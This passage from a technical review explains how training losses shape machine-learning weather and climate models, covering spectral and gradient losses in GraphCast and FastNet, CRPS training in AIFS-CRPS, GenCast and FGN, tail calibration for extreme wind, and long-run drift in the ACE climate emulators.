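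The results for forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022 fit that prediction. In the original GraphCast, cyclones are too weak, and the shortfall grows with lead time. The retrained model keeps them about as strong as they are in ECMWF's analyses. The two models have equivalent position errors. For Hurricane Ian, both have a position error within about 125 km at five days, but the original makes the storm unrealistically weak.

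The analyses limit this improvement because their cyclones are weaker than the observed ones. The same limit appears at weather stations in North America, where the windiest 2 per cent of winter readings start at about 11.5 metres per second, compared with about 10 in the analyses. The retrained model roughly reproduces the winds in the analyses, while the original model's winds are too weak across the whole range. Temperature extremes barely differ between the models, because local elevation largely shapes the temperature field and both networks receive elevation as an input.

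### Three changes to FastNet

FastNet is a global forecasting network that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, develops with the Alan Turing Institute. In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) changed its loss in three ways to see whether more realistic forecasts must be less accurate. They considered two possibilities. Many different networks might have nearly the same squared error, which would make realism an undetermined property, and a developer could pick a realistic network with almost no loss of accuracy. Or the two aims might conflict, so that any gain in realism raises the error, which would make the problem a wrong optimum.

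The experiments used a version of the model with a grid spacing of about 100 km, trained on ERA5 from 1980 to 2020 and tested on 2022. Dunstan and colleagues first continued the training with Subich and colleagues' loss, adding weights to balance the variables and to make fine scales count for more. The forecasts kept realistic energy over a much wider range of scales. RMSE rose by "only a few percent", which roughly matches the one-variable formula.

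That increase in RMSE is small by the standards of model design. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (Daub, Dunstan and colleagues, 2025), the companion report on the original FastNet, reports that changing how grid points connect to the network's internal mesh altered RMSE by about 2 per cent at long lead times. But Dunstan and colleagues computed their scores on a 1.5-degree grid, which leaves out the finest scales, where RMSE would penalise a sharp forecast most. They also applied the new loss in an additional round of training after the squared-error version was complete. Unlike Subich and colleagues, they describe no control with the same extra training.

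Both versions of FastNet have a spurious excess of energy at the scale of the internal mesh, which the spectral loss did not remove. The excess grows with lead time, and it distorted one of the diagnostics. Dunstan and colleagues measured how much each forecast's spectrum differed from ERA5's. For temperature and humidity, the match seemed to improve with lead time because the excess was replacing energy that blurring had removed. When they restricted the measure to larger scales, it showed the squared-error model's forecasts getting steadily worse.

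To remove this artefact, Dunstan and colleagues made a second change, adding the horizontal gradients of each field to the squared-error loss so that the network had to match slopes as well as values. In forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023, the original version produced a honeycomb pattern in the geostrophic wind, the wind calculated from pressure gradients and the Earth's rotation. With gradients in the loss, the pattern was gone even at five days, but RMSE got worse, and at long lead times the storm's centre lay well to the west of its true position. When they added gradients only at the end of training, RMSE deteriorated quickly, and the artefact faded only after about 30 per cent of the original training schedule.

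This result needs a different explanation from blurring. The gradient of an average field equals the average of the gradients, so the conditional mean minimises the new terms as well as the old ones and remains the ideal forecast. The new terms change the compromise made by a network that cannot reach this ideal, and the honeycomb is a by-product of that compromise.

The third change concerned wind. Forecasting networks usually predict an eastward and a northward component. Suppose the wind will blow at 20 metres per second, equally likely from the west or from the south. A network that predicts the mean of each component will forecast 10 for both, which gives a speed of only about 14. Dunstan and colleagues replaced the components in the loss with speed and direction, and gave speed five times the usual weight. Forecast winds were then less biased towards low speeds at all heights, although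 the strongest winds were still too weak. Direction improved in light winds but got worse in strong ones at six hours, which they attribute to their choice of weights.

| Change to FastNet's loss | Main gain | Cost or remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral loss | Realistic energy at finer scales | RMSE a few per cent higher; mesh artefact remains |
| Horizontal gradients | Honeycomb pattern gone | Clearly higher RMSE |
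| Wind speed and direction | Smaller slow bias | Less accurate direction in strong winds |
| All three | Gains largely retained | RMSE very similar to the squared-error model |

The combined model's result is surprising because the spectral and gradient losses each raised RMSE when used alone. At any scale it cannot fully predict, a forecast with realistic amplitude must have a larger squared error than a smoothed one. The combined model could have offset this increase by predicting some scales better, or it may have kept some smoothing. The coarse scoring grid may also hide part of the increase. Dunstan and colleagues present the work as a proof of principle and did not search for the best settings, so it is too early to conclude that forecasts can be made realistic without raising RMSE.

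Dunstan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about RMSE in the 2026 journal version. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* (2026) reports that FastNet matches the Met Office's physics-based Global Model on RMSE and is not yet operational. Matching the Global Model does not show that the new loss function left RMSE no worse, because the version with gradients alone had clearly lost accuracy and still had a lower RMSE than the Global Model.

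Changing the loss can suppress mesh artefacts, although Dunstan and colleagues suspected that the one they found came from the architecture, because the spectral loss left it in place. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) compares squared error with a loss built on wavelets, short wave patterns that capture both the scale and the location of a feature. The model trained on squared error has excess energy at wavelengths tied to its mesh, and the wavelet loss strongly reduces this excess. The model trained with the wavelet loss also generally scores better against surface observations when the score allows for small displacements, but the squared-error model has slightly lower pointwise RMSE.

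### Rain maps with a tolerance for displacement

*Fourier Amplitude and Correlation Loss* (Yan, Foo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar loss earlier, for forecasting rain over the next hour or two. It splits radar images into waves and uses two measures of error. The first is the difference in wave amplitudes, ignoring where the waves lie. The second is based on the correlation between forecast and outcome, ignoring overall brightness. Training starts with correlation alone and switches to amplitude more and more often.

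Both the amplitude and correlation parts of the loss are necessary. On a synthetic test with handwritten digits drifting at randomly disturbed speeds, a network trained on amplitude alone produced meaningless images, with a mean absolute error of 431. Training on correlation alone gave blurred digits, much like those from training on squared error, and a mean absolute error of 185. The combination gave sharp digits and a mean absolute error of 180, but its squared error was 118, compared with 80 for correlation alone.

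Yan and colleagues trained four network designs on real radar data, with squared error and with the new loss. On the American data, the new loss raised absolute error by about 5 to 9 per cent. Their results for France are more mixed, although they write that the skill scores always improve. They measure skill with the critical success index, which is the share of correct forecasts among all hits, misses and false alarms for rain above a threshold. The index fell for all four networks when calculated pixel by pixel, from 0.44 to 0.42 in one of them. Over blocks 16 pixels wide, the same network's index rose from 0.39 to 0.60. The new loss therefore puts heavy rain in about the right area more often but on exactly the right pixel slightly less often, which is probably better for flood warnings.

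The tests also include another synthetic dataset, where blurring should not occur because the digits attract one another along complicated but fully determined paths. Earthformer, one of the stronger networks, predicts these paths almost perfectly with squared error, and changing the loss brings no improvement. The same change made its forecasts of the randomly drifting digits much more realistic. This supports the view that squared error causes blurring because the future is uncertain, rather than because the motion is too complicated for the network to predict. The evidence is slightly weaker because Yan and colleagues also added a final layer to limit the output range and changed the learning-rate schedule.

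### An aerodynamic score with a worst case

Squared error can be a poor proxy even when there is no uncertainty to average over. In 2025 ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, ran a contest to predict air pressure and friction at 260,774 points on the surface of a model airliner. The reference values came from 468 fluid simulations at different speeds, angles and air pressures, and entrants received 312 of them for training. Half the score depended on $R^2$, the share of variation that a model explains. The other half depended on the model's relative error on its worst test simulation for each of the four predicted quantities, averaged over the four.

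Salesses, Sainvitu and Benamara (2026), in *Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction*, describe how they built the winning entry in steps. Enlarging the network raised $R^2$ from 0.943 to 0.965 but left the worst-case error at 0.276. They then replaced squared error with a relative version,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{y_i^2+\varepsilon},$$

which divides each squared error by the squared size of the true value, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero. $R^2$ hardly moved, from 0.965 to 0.967, but the worst-case error fell to 0.251.

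A steady simulation has one answer for each set of conditions, so a perfect prediction minimises both losses. But two networks with nearly equal $R^2$ still differed in worst-case error, depending on which loss they were trained with. The size of the improvement is less certain. About three fifths of it comes from one component of friction, whose worst-case error had risen from 0.393 to 0.471 when the network grew, then fell to 0.409 when the loss changed. The worst-case error for each quantity comes from a single simulation, so it can change considerably by chance.

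The contest score is also a proxy. Salesses and colleagues point out that the organisers' best baseline, which came second, failed to reproduce a shock wave on the upper wing under some conditions despite an $R^2$ of 0.956. Matching the loss to the metric improves the score, but this helps engineers only to the extent that the metric reflects what they need.

### From a better spectrum to better physics

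These experiments leave little doubt that squared error causes much of the smoothing in the networks tested. The GraphCast result is especially persuasive because retraining with the old loss did not sharpen the fine scales, and the new loss changed cyclone strength without changing cyclone position. Smaller effects are less certain because the main comparisons generally use one trained network for each loss, and two runs with the same loss can differ by chance. Subich and colleagues test whether their differences could arise from the choice of dates, but this test does not account for randomness in training.

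The method also works for models that predict distributions. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) uses it to compare twelve loss configurations. In a climate emulator, removing only the spectral part of the loss raised the error in average temperature from 0.20 to 0.94 K, according to *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026).

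We do not yet know whether a better loss helps outside the range of the training data. GraphCast and FastNet were both tested on 2022, a year with much the same climate as the years before it. Subich and colleagues say they have not shown better behaviour in settings such as simulations of a future climate. A network could learn the right amount of variation for today's atmosphere and wrongly reproduce the same amount in a warmer one.

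A forecast with the right spectrum can still be physically wrong. Subich and colleagues call correct amplitudes a necessary condition for a plausible forecast, but the example of a storm that will strike one of two towns shows why they are not sufficient. Treat the two towns as a single spatial scale, with a storm of 20 metres per second equally likely in either. Under the adjusted loss, forecasting the full storm in one town has an expected error of 400. Forecasting a storm of 10 metres per second in both towns lowers the error to 269, and forecasting about 14 in both lowers it to 234, the minimum possible. The best-scoring forecast now has the right total energy, but it still shows two storms when only one will occur.

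FastNet provides some evidence that the spectral loss improved more than just the spectrum. In three-day forecasts of strong storms, the version trained on squared error more often combined a central pressure that was too low with winds that were too weak, although lower pressure normally comes with stronger winds. The version trained on the spectral loss more often predicted a storm that was too weak in both pressure and wind. Dunstan and colleagues describe the differences as subtle, and the two versions' errors overlap heavily.

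## Experiments that train for a probability distribution

When a storm could hit either of two towns, the best single map under Subich and colleagues' adjusted loss still shows two storms. The main alternative is to train a model to produce many maps, some with the storm in one town and some with it in the other, in proportion to the probability of each. The loss then has to measure the quality of the whole set.

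### Scoring a set of possible outcomes

The usual choice is the CRPS, the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. Suppose the outcome will be 0 or 10, with equal chance. A forecaster who always says 5 is always wrong by 5, and the forecast has no spread, so the score is 5. A draw from the correct distribution matches the outcome half the time and is wrong by 10 otherwise, so the first term is 5. Two draws also differ by 10 half the time, so the second term is 2.5 and the score is 2.5. A forecast that exaggerates the spread, giving −5 and 15 equal chance, scores 5 again.

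During training, a developer can usually afford only a few draws for each case, often just two. The loss for two draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ is then

$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|\big).$$

Statisticians call this version the fair CRPS. With two draws, the ordinary formula rewards spread half as much, so a network trained on it would make its ensemble too narrow. But the fair loss is zero whenever one draw matches the outcome exactly, wherever the other lies. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by mixing 95 per cent of the fair score with 5 per cent of the ordinary one.

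### AIFS-CRPS, GenCast and FGN

AIFS-CRPS largely keeps the architecture of AIFS, ECMWF's earlier deterministic model, which trains on squared error. The new version also takes random numbers as input, drawn separately at each point of the network's internal grid, so every run gives a different forecast. AIFS loses fine detail as the forecast lengthens, while members of the AIFS-CRPS ensemble show no visible blurring even at ten days. Lang and colleagues compared the model with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. Its scores were 5 to 20 per cent better for most variables above the surface, but could be worse at about 16 km and above. They attribute this to the training loss, which gives those levels little weight.

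GenCast, from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion, a method best known from image generators. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues train it on past 12-hour changes in the weather. They add random noise of varying strength to the true change, and the network learns to recover that change from the noisy version and the two preceding weather states. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 rounds, which takes 39 runs of the network. Adding the result to the current state gives the predicted weather 12 hours later. Thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast, and repeating the process with new noise produces another ensemble member.

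The network is trained with squared error, so it still predicts a conditional mean, but it can avoid blurring because that mean is also conditioned on the noisy picture. Suppose the clean value is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the noisy value is 7. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, both clean values remain plausible and their mean is 6.9. If the standard deviation is 2, the clean value is almost certainly 10 and the mean is 9.9. As the rounds proceed, the partly cleaned picture fits fewer and fewer futures, until the mean is close to one of them.

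To test how much diffusion contributes, Price and colleagues compared GenCast with GenCast-Perturbed, a deterministic model with the same architecture that makes an ensemble from slightly altered starting states. The forecasts in that ensemble were blurred, and GenCast had a better CRPS on 99 per cent of the combinations of variable, height and lead time. GenCast also did better than ECMWF's ensemble in 2019 on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 such combinations.

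The difference between the two models was larger for peaks than for averages. When Price and colleagues scored averages over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, GenCast-Perturbed was competitive with or better than ECMWF's ensemble on 86 per cent of targets. When they scored the highest value in each area, that share fell to 50 per cent, while GenCast still outperformed the ensemble on 97.6 per cent. One would expect this pattern if blurring flattens peaks but leaves area averages mostly intact.

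FGN, which Google operates as WeatherNext 2, returns to training on the CRPS. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, train four networks separately and take an equal share of the ensemble from each. Members from the same network differ only because of 32 random numbers at each time step, which adjust the network's calculations in the same way everywhere on the globe. On forecasts for 2023, FGN's CRPS was better than GenCast's on 99.9 per cent of targets, and 6.5 per cent better on average.

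| | AIFS-CRPS | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Almost fair CRPS at each point | Squared error in removing noise | Fair CRPS at each point |
| Source of randomness | Separate noise at each point of the internal grid | Noise field over the whole globe | 32 numbers shared by the whole globe |
| Time step | 6 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Network runs per step | 1 | 39 | 1 |

FGN is also about eight times faster than GenCast, although each of its networks has about 180 million parameters, compared with GenCast's 57 million. The larger size explains part of FGN's better scores, but a version with just one smaller network still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

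Training for a distribution no longer needs a large laboratory. In *Otter Weather*, Diaconu, Markou and colleagues (2026) first trained a deterministic model and then fine-tuned it on the CRPS. The larger version, with a grid spacing of 1.5 degrees, took about 30 days of computing on one A100 chip, and its CRPS was 9.7 per cent better than that of ECMWF's ensemble. In *ArchesWeatherGen*, Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026) also started from a deterministic forecast, but used flow matching, a variant of diffusion, to turn it into realistic weather states.

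### What a point-by-point score leaves open

AIFS-CRPS and FGN compute the CRPS separately for each variable at each place, then average the results. The score therefore depends only on the marginals, which are the distributions of each variable at each place. It does not measure how the weather in one place is related to the weather in another, which is part of the joint distribution.

In a simple example, two neighbouring towns always have the same weather. Tomorrow both will have an extra 10 metres per second of wind or neither will, with equal chance. A model draws the wind in each town independently, with the correct odds. Its CRPS is 2.5 in each town, the same as the true distribution would score. Yet half its maps show the extra wind in only one town, which never happens, and it gives a 25 per cent chance of both towns being hit when the true chance is 50 per cent. An emergency service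 that covers both towns would prepare for the wrong situation.

Scoring the average wind over the two towns exposes the error. The true distribution of the average, 0 or 10 with equal chance, scores 2.5. The independent draws give an average of 0, 5 or 10 with chances of one quarter, one half and one quarter, and score worse, at 3.125. This is why Price and colleagues scored areas as well as points.

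The CRPS removes the wrong optimum of squared error at each single point but leaves the joint distribution undetermined. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) shows this with sine waves. The outcome is a wave with a fixed wavelength and a random position, and the forecast is an ensemble of eight randomly placed waves, possibly with a different wavelength. At any one point, a randomly placed sine wave has the same distribution of values whatever its wavelength. The average CRPS is therefore the same for every wavelength, and training on it would not favor the right one.

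Their remedy is to smooth the forecasts and the outcome, score the smoothed fields, and score the remaining fine detail separately. In the sine-wave test, a version with three scales picked out the correct wavelength. They then trained AIFS-CRPS with two scales, starting from the same first stage of training as the ordinary version. For every day of 2019, the two models had almost identical scores, but the ordinary model had more spurious small-scale variation. The difference was clearest in smooth fields such as the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface.

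The two models are nearly a textbook case of an undetermined property. However, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel computed the scores on a 1.5-degree grid, which removes much of the fine detail in which the models differ. The models' scores might have differed a little on the full grid.

### Why FGN learned more than its loss requires

FGN should be vulnerable to the two-town problem, because its loss has no term that links places or variables. Alet and colleagues checked for the problem in several ways and found that FGN does well on the quantities its loss does not score. Its CRPS was better than GenCast's by 6.5 per cent for single points, 7.5 per cent for area maxima and 8.7 per cent for area averages. If FGN had learned the odds at each point but not the links between them, its advantage should have been smaller for areas than for single points.

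FGN's forecasts also preserved links between variables. Its CRPS was 4.8 per cent better than GenCast's for wind speed, which depends on the eastward and northward components together, and 7.8 per cent better for the difference in geopotential between two pressure levels, which matters for tropical cyclones. At lead times of three to five and a half days, FGN's average cyclone tracks were about as accurate as those from GenCast forecasts made a day later. Part of that gain comes from FGN's shorter time step, which helps the tracking software.

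Alet and colleagues suggest that the reason is how randomness enters the network. The network produces 87 million values in a single forecast step but uses only 32 random numbers, so it cannot make the weather in each place vary independently. If one random number drives the weather in both towns, the simplest way to get the odds right in each is to produce a storm in both when the number is high. A network could respond in opposite ways in the two towns and score just as well, but it uses the same parameters at every location, which makes similar responses in similar places easier to learn.

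The last stage of training, in which FGN forecasts up to eight steps in a row, cannot be the main reason it learns joint structure, because the stripped-down FGN learned much of that structure without this stage. The stage may still contribute, since an incoherent map is a poor starting point for the next step and could raise the loss later on.

Alet and colleagues call their explanation speculation, and the architecture does not guarantee the result. They report that one of their training runs produced unstable forecasts, and that they noticed the problem in the power spectra and replaced the run with a new one. The comparison with GenCast shows that FGN's joint structure is better than that of a strong competing model, but it does not measure how far that structure is from the atmosphere's. Averaging over areas of 120 km or more also hides faults at the finest scales, where FGN does less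 well.

### Excess energy at small scales

FGN's humidity forecasts can contain honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh, much like those in FastNet. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, which would force false correlations on neighbouring points. Some smooth fields also have too much energy at short wavelengths, although the excess is tiny compared with the energy of the large-scale weather. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) also found that FGN's forecasts for storms in 2025 had more small-scale energy than ECMWF's analyses in both sea-level pressure and surface wind. The excess in pressure grew with lead time. The excess in wind is less clearly a fault, because ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had one too.

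Early versions of AIFS-CRPS had a worse problem, in which spurious variation began at small scales and spread to larger ones. After 300 hours, the contour lines on a pressure map had become wiggly. Lang and colleagues traced this to the way the model builds each forecast, by adding a predicted change to the previous state. To move a feature, the network has to erase it exactly from its old position, and small remnants accumulate over many steps. The model now adds the change to a coarse copy of the previous state, with points about 300 km apart, so the network has to generate the fine detail anew at each step. A slight excess of variation remains, but it no longer grows much.

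Other developers change the loss. FourCastNet 3, from Nvidia, adds a CRPS computed on the waves that make up each field, at every wavelength the grid can represent. In the storms from 2021 to 2023 that *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* examined, FourCastNet 3's spectrum followed ERA5's at all scales. NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components, has a similar term, but only for wavenumbers up to 80. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that NeuralGCM's winds have too little energy above a wavenumber of about 70. The cutoff in the loss may be the cause, but the physics core also filters out those waves.

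GenCast's diffusion loss trains for the joint distribution, not just the distribution at each point, so a perfect denoiser would in principle reproduce the joint distribution at every scale. The trained model falls short, as Kim and Yoon (2026) explain in *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*. They and their colleagues examined a year of forecasts of wind at jet-stream height. As the forecast lengthens, energy at the smallest scales falls in ECMWF's physics-based models but rises in GenCast. Below about 400 km, GenCast's spectrum flattens into a plateau like that of white noise, which has equal power at every wavenumber.

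A second test supports this reading. Any wind field is the sum of a rotating part and a part that spreads out or converges, and in the real atmosphere the two differ in strength at certain scales. In GenCast's small-scale winds they become equally strong, as they would be in random noise. Maps of how sharply wind energy changes from place to place look grainy for GenCast where those for the other models show the clean edge of the jet stream. Kim and Yoon found the same flat spectrum in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble based on AIFS-CRPS.

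These results seem to conflict with Price and colleagues' finding that GenCast's spectra closely match ERA5's, but they illustrated the match with humidity about 3 km up, while Kim and Yoon studied wind at about 9 km. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found slightly too little small-scale energy in GenCast's surface wind and pressure. A realistic spectrum for one variable is therefore poor evidence that another variable's spectrum is realistic.

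The cause of the noise is uncertain. Chen and colleagues compared winds about 5.5 km up in 50-member forecasts from one date in June 2021. Over four and a half days, small-scale energy fell in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, rose in GenCast and AIFS-ENS, and fluctuated around its starting level in FourCastNet 3. Chen and colleagues suggest that the random input caused the increase, because GenCast and AIFS-ENS use input with no correlation between neighbouring points, while FourCastNet 3 uses smoother input.

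FourCastNet 3 also has a spectral loss, however, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. FGN produces excess energy even though its random numbers have no spatial pattern. The climate emulator ACE2.5-ERA5 also takes in uncorrelated (white) noise, but a spectral term in its loss suppresses the excess. Random input may contribute, but the loss seems at least as important in models trained on the CRPS. The fall in ECMWF's ensemble is also an imperfect standard, because its altered starting states contain some small-scale noise that the forecast can lose.

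### Losses for extreme wind

Even at a single point, training on the CRPS can recover the true distribution only if the model can produce it. Otherwise, training finds a compromise that depends on the score. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz and Romano, 2025) shows that many proper scores, including the CRPS, penalise errors unequally. They can penalise overestimating a property of the distribution, such as its spread, more than underestimating it, or the reverse.

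The compromise can worsen calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and how often events happen. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) show this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using a simulation with two imperfect forecasts. One is calibrated overall but not for extremes, and the other for extremes but not overall. They choose the blend of the two with the best logarithmic score, which depends on the probability density a forecast gives to the actual outcome. That blend gives 72 per cent of the weight to the first forecast. It scores 1.52 (lower is better), against 1.53 and 1.58 for the separate forecasts, but is calibrated neither overall nor for extremes.

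Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues then tested forecasts of real wind speeds at 124 British weather stations, three days ahead. They used three types of statistical model, from a simple formula to neural networks, to correct the Met Office's physics-based ensemble. They defined extreme wind as more than 12.5 metres per second, which about one reading in forty exceeds. A forecast is calibrated for these extremes if they occur as often as it predicts and their strength follows the predicted distribution. None of the three types was calibrated for extremes when trained on the CRPS alone, so greater flexibility did not solve the problem.

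Two additions to the loss improved matters. The first is a threshold-weighted CRPS, which ignores differences between forecast and outcome below the threshold. The second is a direct penalty on miscalibration for extremes. For the simplest model, the changes relative to training on the CRPS alone were as follows, with positive numbers for improvements:

| Term added to the CRPS | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Calibration for extremes |
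|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on overall miscalibration | −0.3% | −1.0% | +17% | −10% |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.1% | +0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Penalty on miscalibration for extremes | −4.8% | −1.2% | −187% | +65% |

The −187 per cent change is less serious than it looks, because the original forecasts were already close to calibrated overall and a small error can easily triple. Even so, the threshold-weighted score seems the better choice, since it gave about two thirds of the improvement for extremes with almost no worsening of CRPS. An earlier experiment, *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024), also found better calibration for extremes after training on this score. Calibration also improved at the windiest group of stations, where the score itself had hardly changed.

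The table also shows that the scores are a poor guide to calibration. Adding the threshold-weighted term improved calibration for extremes by 45 per cent but changed the score designed for extremes by only 0.1 per cent, so a developer comparing the two models by score alone would have judged them equal.

These trade-offs come from fairly small models of one variable, and may be smaller in a global network that can represent many more distributions. FGN was trained on the plain CRPS, and Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found that its forecasts of extreme heat were well calibrated.

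## Long runs: climate emulators and turbulence simulators

A climate emulator repeats its forecast step to simulate decades, and its users want correct averages over many years rather than the correct weather on a particular day. But developers still train it on steps of a few hours to a few days, so the proxy objective matches what users want much less closely than it does for a two-week forecast.

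### A small bias, repeated

Suppose an emulator predicts temperature six hours ahead with an MSE of 1 K², and a change to the network makes every prediction 0.01 K too warm. The MSE rises by the square of the bias, from 1 to 1.0001, which is too small a change to notice on a training curve. But over the 1,460 six-hour steps in a year, the bias would accumulate to about 14.6 K if nothing restored the temperature.

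The real atmosphere limits such a drift because warmer air radiates more heat to space, and an emulator may learn to do the same. If it removes one fortieth of any excess warmth at each step, the drift stops when the removal balances the bias of 0.01 K per step, at 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 K. If it removes only one four-hundredth, the drift stops at 4 K. The long-run error depends on the restoring rate as much as on the bias, and one-step MSE is a poor measure of either. The restoring rate is especially hard to learn because the training data contain no days on which the whole planet is 4 K too warm.

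Perfect training would remove this kind of drift, because the conditional mean has no bias. But networks slightly short of perfect can have nearly equal MSE and very different climates, so MSE does not determine how much a network drifts.

A long run can also go wrong when every step has the lowest possible MSE. Suppose a quantity keeps 90 per cent of its departure from average at each step and also receives an unpredictable random push. The forecast with the lowest MSE leaves out the push, because the push averages zero. After that forecast has been fed back into itself for 40 steps, only 1.5 per cent of the original departure is left. From then on the simulated quantity hardly varies, while the real one keeps fluctuating.

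### What one-step error leaves out of a chaotic system

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, show that networks trained on squared error can get a system's long-run statistics wrong even when the system has no randomness and the network sees its complete state. Only one future is possible in that case, so squared error has the right optimum.

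Their main example is Lorenz '63, a three-variable model of convection whose states settle onto a butterfly-shaped set called an attractor. They trained networks on 10,000 points from a simulated path. One network had an average error below 5 per cent on test points, but when it ran freely, it traced a path that the true system almost never follows. Park and colleagues then added a second term to the loss:

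$$\|F_{\text{nn}}(x)-F(x)\|^2+\lambda\,\|dF_{\text{nn}}(x)-dF(x)\|^2 .$$

Here $F$ is the true step, $F_{\text{nn}}$ is the network's step, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The Jacobian $dF$ is a table of derivatives. It gives the effect of a small change in each variable now on each variable one step later. Networks trained with and without this term predicted single steps about equally well, but their long runs differed:

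| Network | Loss | Error in distribution of states | Error in mean state | Error in Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward | Squared error | 18.97 | 15.22 | 9.70 |
| Simple feed-forward | With derivatives | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Residual | Squared error | 1.36 | 0.78 | 10.85 |
| Residual | With derivatives | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Fourier | Squared error | 10.54 | 9.43 | 22.16 |
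| Fourier | With derivatives | 1.31 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Lyapunov exponents are the average rates at which small disturbances grow or die away. Lorenz '63 has a positive exponent of about 0.9, which describes growth along the attractor, and a negative one of about −14.5, which describes the return of displaced states to the attractor. The networks trained on squared error got the positive exponent roughly right but the negative one wrong, which means they had not learned how displaced states return to the attractor.

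The training states lie on the attractor, so the data contain few examples of a return to it. This may partly explain the problem, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues also trained on data that included states still approaching the attractor, and the statistics were still wrong.

When trained on squared error alone, the residual network has a smaller error in the mean state than the Fourier network trained with derivatives, but its Lyapunov exponents are badly wrong. A model could therefore pass a check of long-run averages even if its response to disturbances is unrealistic.

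Park and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain why derivatives matter. In certain chaotic systems, a model whose values and derivatives are both close to the true ones always stays near some true path of the system. If that path is typical, the model's long-run averages must be nearly right. But this condition can fail, as it did for one simple map with atypical paths, where networks produced the wrong statistics even though they matched the derivatives well.

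The remedy takes a lot of computation for large systems, since a Jacobian has one entry for every pair of variables. Lorenz '63 needs 9 entries, while GraphCast's 236 million outputs would need about 56 quadrillion. The largest system that Park and colleagues tried has 127 variables. Their best network trained with derivatives got more than half of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents to within 10 per cent, compared with 2 for squared error. For the real atmosphere, the derivatives would have to come from a physics-based model, because a record of past weather contains no second version of the same day with a small change.

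### Three years of one climate emulator

The Allen Institute for AI's ACE climate emulators show the same problem. Between 2023 and 2026, the institute's researchers rebuilt the emulator several times and reported how its long runs changed.

Watt-Meyer, Dresdner and colleagues (2023), in *ACE*, trained the first version to imitate a physics-based atmosphere model, using 100 years of that model's output and a loss that covered a single six-hour step. They trained it five times, changing only the random seed that sets the network's initial parameters. The validation loss, the error on data kept out of training, was very similar for all five, and all five ran stably for ten years, but their climate biases differed by up to a factor of four, depending on the variable. Because the validation loss could not identify the best of the five, they chose one by running a ten-year simulation with each.

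Some quantities also drifted in the first version of ACE. It did not keep the total mass of air constant, and its global average surface pressure wandered unrealistically. Its successor, ACE2, corrects its output at every step so that the mass of dry air stays constant and the moisture budget balances. Without these corrections, the pressure due to dry air strayed by up to 20 pascals. The corrections take little compute and are very effective, but they only work for quantities with a known conservation law, and they hardly changed the geographical pattern of ACE2's errors.

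In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) also changed how they chose which version of the network to keep. ACE2's loss covers 12 hours, or two steps, while a 100-year simulation takes about 146,000 steps. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they ran eight five-year simulations. They kept the version with the smallest errors in its five-year averages, whatever its loss.

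In these tests, validation loss was a poor guide to climate error. The loss fell steadily throughout training. Climate error fell for roughly the first 50,000 updates, but after that it sometimes rose, and in some runs it later fell again. Networks trained on ERA5 ended with about twice the validation loss of networks trained on output from a physics-based model, probably because ERA5 is harder to predict, but their climate errors were about the same.

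A climate score is still a proxy, and Watt-Meyer and colleagues had to adjust theirs twice. Simulations that all began in 1996 were a worse guide than simulations spread over 1940 to 2000, so the team used the wider set to choose among four training runs. Errors in stratospheric moisture also dominated the average over variables, so the team cut the weight of stratospheric moisture to a tenth.

In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) connected the emulator to a simplified ocean and trained it on climates with one, two and four times the CO2 concentration of 1997. Climate skill typically peaked before epoch 15, although the training loss might not have converged even by epoch 30. This looks like overoptimisation, but it could also be ordinary overfitting, because Clark and colleagues compare climate skill only with the training loss. ACE2 is a more convincing case of overoptimisation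 because its climate error could rise while its error on unseen data was still falling.

Choosing by climate skill is affordable because emulators are so fast. Clark and colleagues ran 24 five-year simulations after each epoch, or 3,600 simulated years over the whole of training. At the emulator's usual speed, that takes about 58 hours on one chip. The physics-based model it imitates would need about ten months on 864 processor cores. Repeating the training with several seeds costs much more:

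| Emulator | Time covered by the loss | GPU-hours per training run | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 6 hours | about 250 | 5 |
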